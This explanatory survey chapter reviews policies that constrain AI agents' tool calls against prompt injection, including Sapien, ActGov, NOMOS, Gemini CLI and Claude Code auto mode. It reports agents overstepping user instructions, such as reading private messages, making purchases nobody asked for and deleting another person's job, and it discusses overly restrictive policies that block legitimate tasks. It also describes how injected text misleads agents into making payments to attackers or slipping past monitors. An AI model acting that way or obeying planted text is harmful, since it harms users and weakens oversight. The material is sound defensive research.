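| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien with Gemini 3.8 Flash ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for AllowList.

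AllowList does well on AgentDojo because most of the attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. The ToolFence paper reports the same finding. On Toolathlon, where the attacks use the task's own tools, Sapien's advantage is much larger. The differences between models on the 20-task sample are less certain, since a single attack changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

AllowList is also a weak baseline. Tiffany and colleagues describe it as Conseca-style, but unlike Conseca, it does not constrain arguments. It also writes its policy in one model call, whereas Sapien's generator drafts a policy and corrects it against a checklist in a second call. Sapien's lead therefore combines the effects of argument rules, state and self-correction. To measure what state contributes, the evaluation would need to compare Sapien with a system that sets its argument rules in advance, such as Conseca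 or Progent without updates, but it includes neither.

### Attacks that the policies allowed

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that succeeded against Sapien by cause:

| Cause | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The attack turns on the meaning of content | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy is looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy leaves read-only tools open | 16.1% | None |

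The AgentDojo shares correspond to 223 successful attacks across the four models. In most attacks that depend on meaning, the agent makes a permitted call with harmful content. One Toolathlon task asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker's goal is to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent writes to the right file at the right time, and only the text is wrong. Sapien either leaves such text unconstrained or has a judge check it, and the method assumes the attacker has fooled the judge. The same category includes holes that the generator filled from attacker-controlled instructions.

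In AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks have the same goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence. The agent can do this in its final answer without calling a tool, so no policy on tool calls can prevent it. DRIFT's isolator is meant to prevent such attacks by removing planted text from the agent's memory.

The loose policies are mistakes by the generator. On Toolathlon, it often named a code repository or folder when it could have named the exact file, which let the agent alter other files there. One AgentDojo policy restricted which payment the agent could update but not the new recipient. Another misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unconstrained. Checking the policy against the tool's definition would catch that error, and Progent's 2025 type checker does something similar.

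The generator often leaves read-only tools unrestricted, partly so that the agent can explore. This leaves the agent open to an AgentDojo attack whose only goal is to make it visit the attacker's web page. Restricting those tools would stop the attack but could break tasks that need pages nobody foresaw.

### Utility and its causes

Sapien reduces utility only slightly on both benchmarks. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than without a policy, and at most two fewer with AllowList. On all of Toolathlon, Sapien came within 4% of the unrestricted success rate. On the 20-task sample, the four models together completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without a policy.

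Toolathlon is so hard that completion rates miss some of the harm done by wrongly blocking an agent's steps. The best model in the original tests in *The Tool Decathlon*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. In the 2026 sample, unrestricted agents failed 35 of the 80 runs, and a policy that wrongly blocks a step in one of those runs does not lower the completion rate.

Most of the harm came from wrong guesses about data that the generator had not seen. In one case, a predicate required a hotel name as the user had written it, but the database stored a shorter version. In another, a judge rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's records listed it as a single payment. Some policies left out a read tool that the agent needed. Isolating the generator makes such errors likely, and more detailed rules create more opportunities for them.

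Agents recovered from denials more often on Toolathlon than on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 233 calls, and the agent resolved 84% of them within one retry. On AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls in 388 runs. An allowed call followed only 17 of those blocks, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. Most of the blocks stopped the one action that the task required, such as changing a payment, so the agent had no other way to complete the task.

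A fixed order of calls can also rule out a safe workaround when a tool breaks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Detour Is the Danger* that an agent can recover securely without repeating the original sequence of tools. In their experiments, when services failed, helping the agent find a permitted route raised one model's completion rate by 22.2 percentage points over blocking alone. Sapien returns the failed test to the agent but does not rewrite a policy whose planned route has become impossible.

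AllowList completed fewer Toolathlon tasks than Sapien with three of the four models and the same number with Opus 5. A generator that can only permit or forbid a whole tool sometimes forbids one that the task needs. In an AgentDojo task with an emailed to-do list, AllowList withheld `send_email` because the request did not mention emails, so the agent could not send the reply required by the list. Sapien used a hole, and the sub-policy permitted a reply only to the sender.

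### Time spent writing the policy

Writing a Sapien policy took 43–100 seconds per AgentDojo task, depending on the model, compared with 18–23 seconds for an allowlist. On short tasks this is most of the running time:

| Average time per task | No policy | AllowList | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, range across four models | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

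Policy writing accounted for 65–69% of Sapien's time on AgentDojo but only 21% on Toolathlon, where it took 148 seconds per task. A task with a deferred hole needed another 74–196 seconds to fill it. The model judges added 1.4–3.5 seconds per AgentDojo task.

On Toolathlon, Sapien recovered some of this time by guiding the agent. On tasks the agent completed both with and without a policy, it needed 19.9% fewer turns with Sapien, probably because the policy laid out the expected steps. AgentDojo tasks usually finish in three or four turns, so there are few turns to cut.

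Tiffany and colleagues propose reusing policy templates for similar requests, using smaller models for easy policies, and letting the agent start once the first stage of its policy is ready. Reuse would help most with routine jobs such as refunds, where only the names and amounts change. Using smaller models is riskier, because any error in the policy stays in force for the whole task.

### Vague requests and broad tools

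Sapien permits every action that fits a vague request, so the refund policy allows a refund to either of the two people who sent money last week. If two people called Bob have emailed the user, a request to "reply to Bob" lets the agent reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker. A request to "handle my inbox" allows far more. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a later version could detect vague requests and ask the user to clarify them before writing the policy. But some ambiguities appear only in the data. The system can't know that two people sent money until the agent has read the history, so it would have to ask at that point, as CapLite does.

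Broad tools pose a different problem. The arguments of `send_money` show what the call will do, but the argument of `run_python` is a whole program, and simple tests on arguments cannot determine a program's effects before it runs. In the Toolathlon experiments, Tiffany and colleagues denied the Python tool to every agent, including the unrestricted one, and required Sapien's policies to name the terminal commands they permitted. The results therefore apply to agents with narrow tools and provide little evidence about coding agents, which spend much of their time running programs.

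For those agents, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records the command's requests to the operating system. From these requests, the monitor infers actions such as reading, copying or uploading a file. It applies the changes to the real system only if a stateful policy permits them. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report to an outside site. If the agent then copies a confidential inventory into the report, the monitor marks the report as sensitive and refuses the same upload command.

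Tether's policy is a shared set of rules, with labels for files and sites that the researchers set from each task's description, so using it still requires working out what each task needs. Tether also cannot detect whether a program used the data it opened. A text search across every folder counts as reading any secret files in them, and such commands caused 17 of the monitor's 74 false alarms on harmless runs. Google's assistant, Gemini, takes a more layered approach, according to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*. It runs code in isolated virtual machines, and a separate component uses fixed rules and a language model to vet commands and scripts before they run.

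## Experiments on the quality of machine-written policies

Sapien's generator sometimes gave the agent access to a whole folder when the task needed one file, and sometimes blocked a step the task required. Between August and October 2026, several studies measured how often policies contain such errors and tested ways to find them before a policy takes effect.

### Two errors in one refund policy

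Suppose the person who sent the user money last week was Dana Lee. She sent 40 pounds and is not one of the user's saved payees. The ideal policy permits one payment of 40 pounds to Dana. A policy is too broad if it permits calls that the refund does not need, and too tight if it forbids a call that the refund does need. Three invented rules show how the errors combine:

| Rule for `send_money` | Too broad? | Too tight? |
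|---|---|---|
| Any recipient, at most 100 pounds | Yes, a stranger could receive 100 pounds | No |
| Saved payees only, any amount | Yes, Ben could receive 900 pounds | Yes, Dana cannot receive anything |
| Only a recipient named in the request | No | Yes, the request names nobody |

The rule about saved payees makes both errors at once, so a study has to count them separately. Attack success and utility are only rough measures of each error.

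A more direct method is to list the permissions each task needs and compare them with the permissions the policy grants. For task *i*, let *N*ᵢ be the set of needed permissions and *G*ᵢ the set of granted ones. Three measures follow:

- Overshoot is the share of tasks with *G*ᵢ ∖ *N*ᵢ ≠ ∅, meaning that the agent received at least one permission it did not need.
- Undershoot is the share of tasks with *N*ᵢ ∖ *G*ᵢ ≠ ∅, meaning that the agent lacked at least one permission it needed.
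- Weighted excess is the average over all tasks of Σ *w*(*p*) for *p* in *G*ᵢ ∖ *N*ᵢ, where the weight *w* is 3 for the riskiest permissions, 2 for the middle group and 1 for the safest.

### Withholding credentials when a task is assigned

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, applied these measures to 600 tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Companies often give an agent every credential (a password or key that opens a service) that an employee in the same role might ever need. In Noyan's design, the agent instead starts each task with only the credentials for that task. The system chooses among 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, and grants one only if three components agree:

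- a fixed ceiling for the department;
- a classifier, which reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission;
- a short list of forbidden combinations, such as reading an uploaded file and making web requests.

Noyan compared two main classifiers on 100 held-out tasks: RoBERTa-large, a small language model that Noyan trained on the other 500 tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, with six examples in its prompt. Both classifiers required higher confidence to grant riskier permissions.

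| Measure | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 23% | 42% |
| Undershoot | 21% | 11% |
| Weighted excess per task | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Undershoot, the share of tasks left without a permission they needed, had to be below 10%, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, had to be at least 0.90. Neither classifier met both conditions at any of the six confidence-threshold settings. At the strictest setting, RoBERTa-large's precision rose to 0.941, but its undershoot was 27%. At its loosest setting, Haiku's undershoot fell to 10%, but its precision fell to 0.697.

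Noyan also reports that the full system removed 84.4% of the weighted permissions that an agent with all 15 would hold, compared with 27.9% for the department ceilings alone. This figure includes needed permissions that the system removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The other results imply that an error-free classifier would score at most about 85%. The system's score is close to that, even though 23% of the tasks lacked a permission they needed.

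A hijacked agent that gets around the enforcer can still use any credential it holds or send it to an attacker, so withholding a credential protects the user where denying a call may not. But a credential usually opens a whole service, so Dana's refund still needs an enforcer that checks the recipient. Noyan found a similar problem with `database_read`, which covers both harmless and sensitive data and accounted for 34% of RoBERTa-large's weighted excess at the recommended setting. Noyan concludes that finer permissions would now help more than a better classifier.

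Withholding permissions also requires a decision before anyone knows what the agent will do. Noyan tested the case where an attacker bypasses the classifier, leaving only the ceilings and forbidden combinations. In the three departments whose ceilings contained a forbidden combination, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in the combination. An enforcer that waited for the agent to use one permission before denying the other would have let the remaining 56 tasks continue. Noyan recommends this approach for the forbidden combinations but did not test it.

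All 600 tasks are legitimate, so the error rates describe ordinary work. An attacker who can alter a task description could make the classifier grant too much. The classifier was also trained and run on the same six departments, so its results may not hold for a new department.

### Policies learned from sample tasks

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe a system that learns one set of rules for a group of tools and then applies it to many requests. It does so before the agent goes into use:

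1. A model receives the tool definitions, sample tasks with the calls that complete them, and records of past attacks. It proposes a set of rules.
2. Z3, the solver that Progent uses to find overlapping rules, checks whether the proposed rules can ever violate safety conditions that people have set in advance.
3. The agent attempts the sample tasks under the rules. If a rule blocks legitimate work or lets an attack through, the model revises it and the solver checks the set again.
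4. An administrator reviews the final rules, which then stay fixed.

Code applies the rules to a short record of facts about each proposed call. For a payment, the record includes the recipient's role and where the recipient's name came from. Code fills in most of the facts. A model supplies a few that depend on meaning, but it must choose from a fixed list. For the source of a name, the list includes "explicit user target" and "untrusted injected content". One group of rules limits each request to the tools and resources it needs, another contains general prohibitions, and a third requires approval in doubtful cases.

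For the main experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote the rules over ten rounds of revision with human review. Zhang and colleagues then removed the human review, cut the process to five rounds and compared three models as policy writers: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5. They also applied the rules learned on AgentDojo to AgentDyn. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran the agent every time.

| Policy in force on AgentDyn | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
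|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Learned on AgentDyn, by GPT-5.5 with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Learned on AgentDyn, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Learned on AgentDyn, by the other two models | 31.7% and 28.3% | 0.7% and 0.4% |
| Learned on AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0.0% |

Judged by attack success alone, the policy from AgentDojo is the best, but the agent completed only 6 of 60 tasks under it. The three models' policies barely differ in security, since the gap between attack success rates of 0.7% and 0.4% is one attack out of 280, but they differ by 15 tasks in utility. All of them are too restrictive, and the weaker models wrote the most restrictive rules. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have had an advantage because it was also the agent whose failures guided the revisions.

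Even the 60.0% figure may overstate the method's utility. Zhang and colleagues used half of each benchmark's attack cases for learning and half for testing. But the utility figures on AgentDyn match counts out of all 60 user tasks, so the policy writer had probably seen many of the tasks used to measure utility. The fall from 60.0% to 10.0% would then reflect unfamiliar tasks as well as unfamiliar tools. On AgentDojo, the figures match counts out of 49 of the 97 tasks, which suggests that the split there separated the tasks too. Utility on AgentDojo was 87.8% without a policy, 75.5% with rules learned on AgentDojo and 22.4% with rules learned on AgentDyn.

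The rules transfer badly partly because several of those learned on AgentDyn concern details of its tasks, such as whether the agent may read an account balance after making a payment. The prompts also allow the policy writer to remove permissions in response to evidence from attacks, but not to add them. On an unfamiliar task, the agent is therefore subject to prohibitions that suit other tasks and has no permissions suited to the new one. Wrongly blocking an action is safe, but an agent that fails nine tasks in ten is of little use, and its owner would probably switch the policy off.

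### Checking rules against the tools

A company often has a written policy already, such as the rules an airline gives its customer-service staff. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a document into a gate, a policy enforcer made of ordinary code. The compiler works in four passes:

1. Code splits the document into clauses.
2. A model turns each clause into candidate rules. Every rule names the tools it covers and a condition that blocks them, which the model must choose from a fixed vocabulary that people have prepared. The model does this five times.
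3. Code compares every candidate with the tool definitions, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work.
4. Code keeps the rules that a majority of the five runs produced, and stores each with the sentence it came from.

Because a rule contains only names from fixed lists, the third pass needs neither a solver nor a model. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, and counted the defects that this pass found:

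| Defect in a candidate rule | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| It blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| It demands confirmation for tools that only read | 5 | 0 |
| It depends on an argument that the tool does not have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy its condition | 5 | 0 |
| It covers every tool and the code cannot narrow it | 11 | 2 |
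| Total | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

One retail clause requires staff to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned it into a rule that blocked all tools until authentication, including the two that look up a customer's identity, so authentication would have been impossible. The check removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest. Most other candidate rules were duplicates, and the compiler ended with ten airline rules and five retail rules.

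Yu and colleagues tested what would happen without the checks by generating a new set of candidates with the third pass switched off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors. One of its airline rules required authentication, but the airline had no tool for that, so the rule would have refused every call.

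A rule can also pass every check and still forbid the wrong thing. One such rule came from a telecom policy that tells staff to check that a bill is overdue before they send a payment request. The model wrote a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded runs of an agent without a gate. In successful runs, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. It applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line but refused none of 44 calls, so only the payment half of the rule needed repair.

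Replay is an easy way to test for rules that are too tight, if suitable runs have been recorded. It is much less useful for finding rules that are too broad, because a rule that permits everything refuses none of the recorded calls. Finding those rules requires attacks, or an adversary that searches the policy for harmful calls, as in the evaluation of Sapien.

Among calls that changed something, the finished gate reduced the share that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues identified violations using separate rules that they had written by hand. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, since most of those it had attempted before were violations. The compiler is proprietary, so nobody outside the company can repeat the compilation, but Yu and colleagues have published the resulting rules.

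### What verification proves

Recall that *A* is the set of trajectories that do the user's task appropriately and *P* the set that the policy permits. Verification examines *P*. In ActGov, people state a safety condition *S*, and the solver looks for a record *r* and a decision *v* such that

*r* ∈ *R* ∧ Π(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*S*(*r*, *v*),

where *R* contains every possible record and Π(*r*, *v*) means that the rules give decision *v* for *r*. If the solver finds no solution, the rules satisfy *S* for every record, including records that no test has produced. For refunds, *S* might state that no payment goes to a recipient whose name came from untrusted text. NOMOS establishes less. Each of its rules can function on its own, but two rules can pass the checks separately and still block each other.

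In both systems, code applies the formal rules exactly as written, so the gate's decisions match the rules. Neither check contains a description of *A* or can detect that the rules differ from what the user wanted. Such differences can arise at several points between the user's intention and the decision on a call.

ActGov's proof covers its rules but assumes that the record they are applied to is correct. A model fills in that record and may get it wrong. If it labels an account number from a stranger's note as part of the user's task, the verified rule permits a payment to that account.

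A formal rule may also forbid more than the written policy does. The airline's policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows those passengers to change cabin. NOMOS applied the prohibition to the tool that handles both, so the gate refused cabin changes that the airline permits. The handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used for scoring contained the same mistake, which they discovered only when they reviewed individual refusals. In an AgentDojo travel task, the compiled rule was instead too permissive. The written policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. Because the user had asked the agent to send an email, the rule allowed a planted calendar event.

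Finally, a rule can accurately encode a policy sentence that does not suit the task. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each setting. Their Slack policy let the agent write only to people, channels and addresses that the user had named. When the agent was gemma-4-26B, a small open model from Google, no attack on Slack succeeded, but utility fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack tasks often ask the agent to act on a link or name found in a message, and the rule treats such a target the same as an attacker's.

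Payments show how much the choice of rule matters. Yu and colleagues ran Progent and NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks, again with gemma-4-26B, which also wrote Progent's policies:

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 46.5% |
| Progent | 62.5% | 5.6% |
| NOMOS | 70.8% | 0.0% |

Sixteen attacks succeeded against Progent, twelve on two requests to pay a bill and four on refunds. None of these requests named the recipient's account, so Progent's policies allowed payments to the attacker's account. NOMOS applied a standing rule that money may go only to people the user has named or who already appear in the transaction history. This rule would permit Dana's refund and stop a payment to a stranger, but it would also permit a payment to anyone else in the history. In 8 of 288 attack cases, the planted text led the agent to pay such a person,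 which the benchmark does not count as a successful attack. For one of the two bills, the account number appeared only in the bill itself, so NOMOS refused the legitimate payment along with the attacker's.

### Asking people to write or check the rules

A person may have to judge what the user wanted when software cannot. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) had a model draft two candidate policies for each benchmark task, then checked them by hand. They supplied missing policies for ten requests and gave these to the model as examples. With the checked policies, no attack succeeded on AgentDyn, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence, partly because each refusal included instructions on which data to use instead. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may remain and leave fully automatic policy writing to future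 work. Their results therefore show how well policies can work after experts have corrected them.

Most users are not experts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. There was no attacker, and the assistant overstepped by itself. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

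- They approved or denied every action.
- A model reviewed the actions, let eight run and referred the other ten to the participant.
- They set a rule in advance for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data). The rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| Measure | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
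| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about excessive actions | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of questions | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had less protection than people who approved every action. Yan estimates the gap at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) after adjusting for the individual actions and their order. Protection was also 14.5 points lower than with the model's review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

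The rules were weak because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually approved the action. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. For private data, "never" would have blocked two excessive actions and no necessary ones. Participants could not have known this when they set the rule, and only 10 of 35 chose it. The model's review performed well by comparison. It referred all seven excessive actions to the participants, so a person had approved every one that ran in that group.

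The study used a scripted day without real money or data, and people may take more care with their own accounts. Yan also recruited the last participants only for the group that wrote its own rules, which weakens the random assignment. Among the first 94 participants, whom Yan assigned at random, the gap was similar, at 25.0 points. It is not clear from the data why people who wrote their own rules approved more often.

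Enforcing a rule such as "never delete" also requires deciding which tools delete things. In Yan's system, Claude Sonnet 5 decides this from each tool's name, description and list of arguments, although the study with participants used fixed labels. Three people labelled 120 tools for comparison. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category of action using the model's labels, the rules let through 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools they should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to the user changed these figures to 11% and 7%. Across ten repeated runs, the model's labels for what a tool does were inconsistent for five of ten difficult tools.

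Yan suggests that an assistant could learn narrower rules from the answers people give. After a user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. The user would then judge a specific rule based on known examples, but Yan has not yet tested whether people would judge it better.

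## Gemini CLI and other products that check tool calls

Several commercial products check an agent's tool calls before they run, mostly against rules that apply to every task. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional checker that writes a policy for each request. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Langflow have a model turn a company's written rules into code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a model judge risky actions one at a time, without a policy for the task.

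### Gemini CLI's rules and priorities

A rule in Gemini CLI consists of conditions, a decision and a priority. Google's *Policy engine* explains that the conditions can cover the tool's name, its arguments and the mode the program is running in. The decision is to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. Ordinary code tests the arguments by writing them as a line of JSON and matching it against a regular expression.

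Every rule also belongs to a tier with a base number: 1 for Google's built-in rules, 2 for extensions, 4 for the user and 5 for an administrator. Tier 3, meant for rules stored with a project, currently has no effect. The engine calculates

final priority = tier base + (priority in the file) / 1000.

The priority in the file runs from 0 to 999, so the fraction is always below 1 and a user's rule cannot outrank an administrator's. The engine checks the rules from highest to lowest final priority and applies the first one that matches.

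Suppose Gemini CLI handles the refund through a bank's MCP server under three invented rules:

| Rule | Author | Priority in the file | Final priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny `send_money` if the amount has four or more digits | Administrator | 20 | 5.020 |
| Ask before any `send_money` | User | 100 | 4.100 |
| Allow `list_transactions` | User | 50 | 4.050 |

The engine denies a payment of 5,000 under the first rule. A payment of 40 to Ben falls under the second rule, so the user has to approve it. A payment of 40 to a stranger also falls under the second rule, because the rules contain nothing about the current request, so the user has to notice the wrong name. If a scheduled script runs the agent with nobody present, the engine treats "ask" as "deny" and the refund fails.

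A rule that denies a tool regardless of its arguments also hides the tool from the model, so the agent does not waste steps proposing it. The rule against large payments leaves `send_money` visible because smaller payments are still possible.

By default, Gemini CLI runs read-only tools without asking, but it asks the user before it writes a file or runs a shell command. If the user has enabled the option, they can also choose at the prompt to allow a tool in all future sessions. This saves time, but it conflicts with the principle of least privilege because the permission remains after the task that needed it ends.

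Shell commands are the hardest calls to describe with such rules. A rule can deny every command that begins with `rm -rf`, which deletes folders, but a script with a different command line can delete the same files. Redirecting a command's output, for example into a file, is one common gap, so Gemini CLI asks for confirmation unless the rule that allows the command also permits redirection.

### The optional Conseca checker

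Gemini CLI also has a setting called `security.enableConseca`, which includes the name of Tsai and Bagdasarian's framework, Conseca. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* describes the setting as a "context-aware security checker" that uses a language model to generate and enforce policies for tool use based on the user's prompt. It is off by default, and changing it requires a restart.

The entry does not specify which model is used, what it reads besides the prompt, or whether a call goes through after an error or timeout. It also doesn't make clear whether a model or ordinary code checks each call against the policy. The phrase "generate and enforce" suggests that a model is involved, whereas in the Conseca paper ordinary code does the check. If a model does it, text in a call's arguments could mislead the model, even if the policy came only from trusted input. A developer who wants the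 paper's guarantee would need to confirm in the installed version's source code that ordinary code does the check.

Google presents the checker as an additional layer of protection. Neither Google's configuration page nor its guide to the policy engine gives an error rate for the checker. The paper's results come from a different agent, an older model and only 20 tasks, so they don't show how often the checker is wrong.

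### Plain-English rules turned into code

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a policy service for agents that run on its AgentCore platform. It released the service for general use on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A developer describes a rule in English, and a model translates it into Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* uses the example of an agent that may process refunds below $500. A simplified version of the resulting rule looks like this:

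```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 &&
       principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" };
```

In a Cedar policy for a gateway that receives tool calls, the principal is the caller, the action is the tool, the resource is the gateway, and `context.input` holds the arguments. Cedar denies a call unless a "permit" rule covers it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit".

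AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes how the service checks a rule before it takes effect. The service compares the rule with the tool definitions, then uses automated reasoning to flag rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It outputs candidate rules for a person to review. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, the service deletes these candidates after seven days but keeps any policy the customer has created from them.

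The enforcer runs in a gateway, a separate service that the agent's tool calls pass through, so a hijacked agent cannot change the check and a developer can rewrite the agent without changing the policy. Like Progent's proxy, the gateway checks only the calls sent through it.

The remaining weak point is the English sentence. AWS warns against conditions such as a "reasonable" amount and recommends a figure instead, but even a precise sentence can omit a condition. The refund rule above lets the agent pay $499 to any customer, even one the company owes nothing, any number of times. The rule is valid Cedar and can be useful, so only someone who knows the business can tell that a condition is missing.

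AWS appears to have addressed the lack of a limit on repeated calls. A repost of AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a second policy language, Dogwood, whose rules can cover the order, frequency and cumulative effect of calls. A company could use such a rule to cap the total an agent refunds in a day.

Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, has a model write the program that checks tool calls. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* describes a component based on software called ToolGuard. A model first turns the company's written rules into specifications for each tool, then turns the specifications into executable code. Langflow saves this code and runs it before the tools. Later runs can reuse the code without calling a model to write it again.

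General program code, such as Sapien's Python functions, can express conditions that Cedar cannot, but it is harder to analyse. Langflow's page doesn't describe anything like AWS's automated reasoning. A developer can at least compare the specification from the first step with the original rule before trusting the code from the second.

Neither AWS's guides to writing policies nor Langflow's page gives an error rate for the translation. One is needed because many of the machine-written rules in the NOMOS experiments had defects. AgentCore and Langflow also write each rule once for many tasks. They can cap refunds for everyone, but when a user asks for a 40-pound refund for Ben, they do not narrow the policy to allow only that refund.

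### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user before most commands and file changes. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many had also written rules to avoid being asked. By June 2026, 48% of active command-line users had a rule that allowed any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is about as permissive.

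Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a model judge, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reported its launch on 24 March 2026, and since 14 August it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order of decisions:

1. Code applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It ignores allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary programs, since those commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
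2. Code approves reads and most edits inside the working folder.
3. The classifier judges everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. After a block, the agent learns that the classifier refused the action and looks for another way.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier's prompt contains fixed instructions and three lists that customers can edit: trusted places, kinds of action to block, and exceptions. The classifier has no policy specific to the task. It reads the user's messages and decides whether they authorise the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode is designed to block this because the job could belong to somebody else.

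To save time, the classifier works in two passes. The first returns a single yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second pass reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding.

The classifier receives neither the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, nor tool results, which might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped its instructions.

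With the tool results removed, the classifier in a task like the refund would see a payment to Ben but not the transaction history. It could not tell whether his name came from a bank record or a stranger's note, or whether the agent had made it up. ToolFence, ROPE and Sapien all use code to check where such a value came from. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection from planted text. A separate scanner reads the tool results, but it only warns the agent about suspicious passages, while DRIFT's isolator removes them.

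### Error rates for auto mode

Anthropic published these results at launch:

| Measure | Cases | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tool calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overstepping actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data theft missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes about 95% of the false alarms but also clears some actions that the first had rightly stopped. The 17% miss rate is based on nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

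In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers may have been less careful because nothing of their own was at risk. People who reviewed every action in Yan's study did much better, but they had only 18 to review. Repetition seems to explain part of the gap, because the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

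Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. People chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could account for some of that gap.

Deliberate attacks are a harder test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The revised classifier missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

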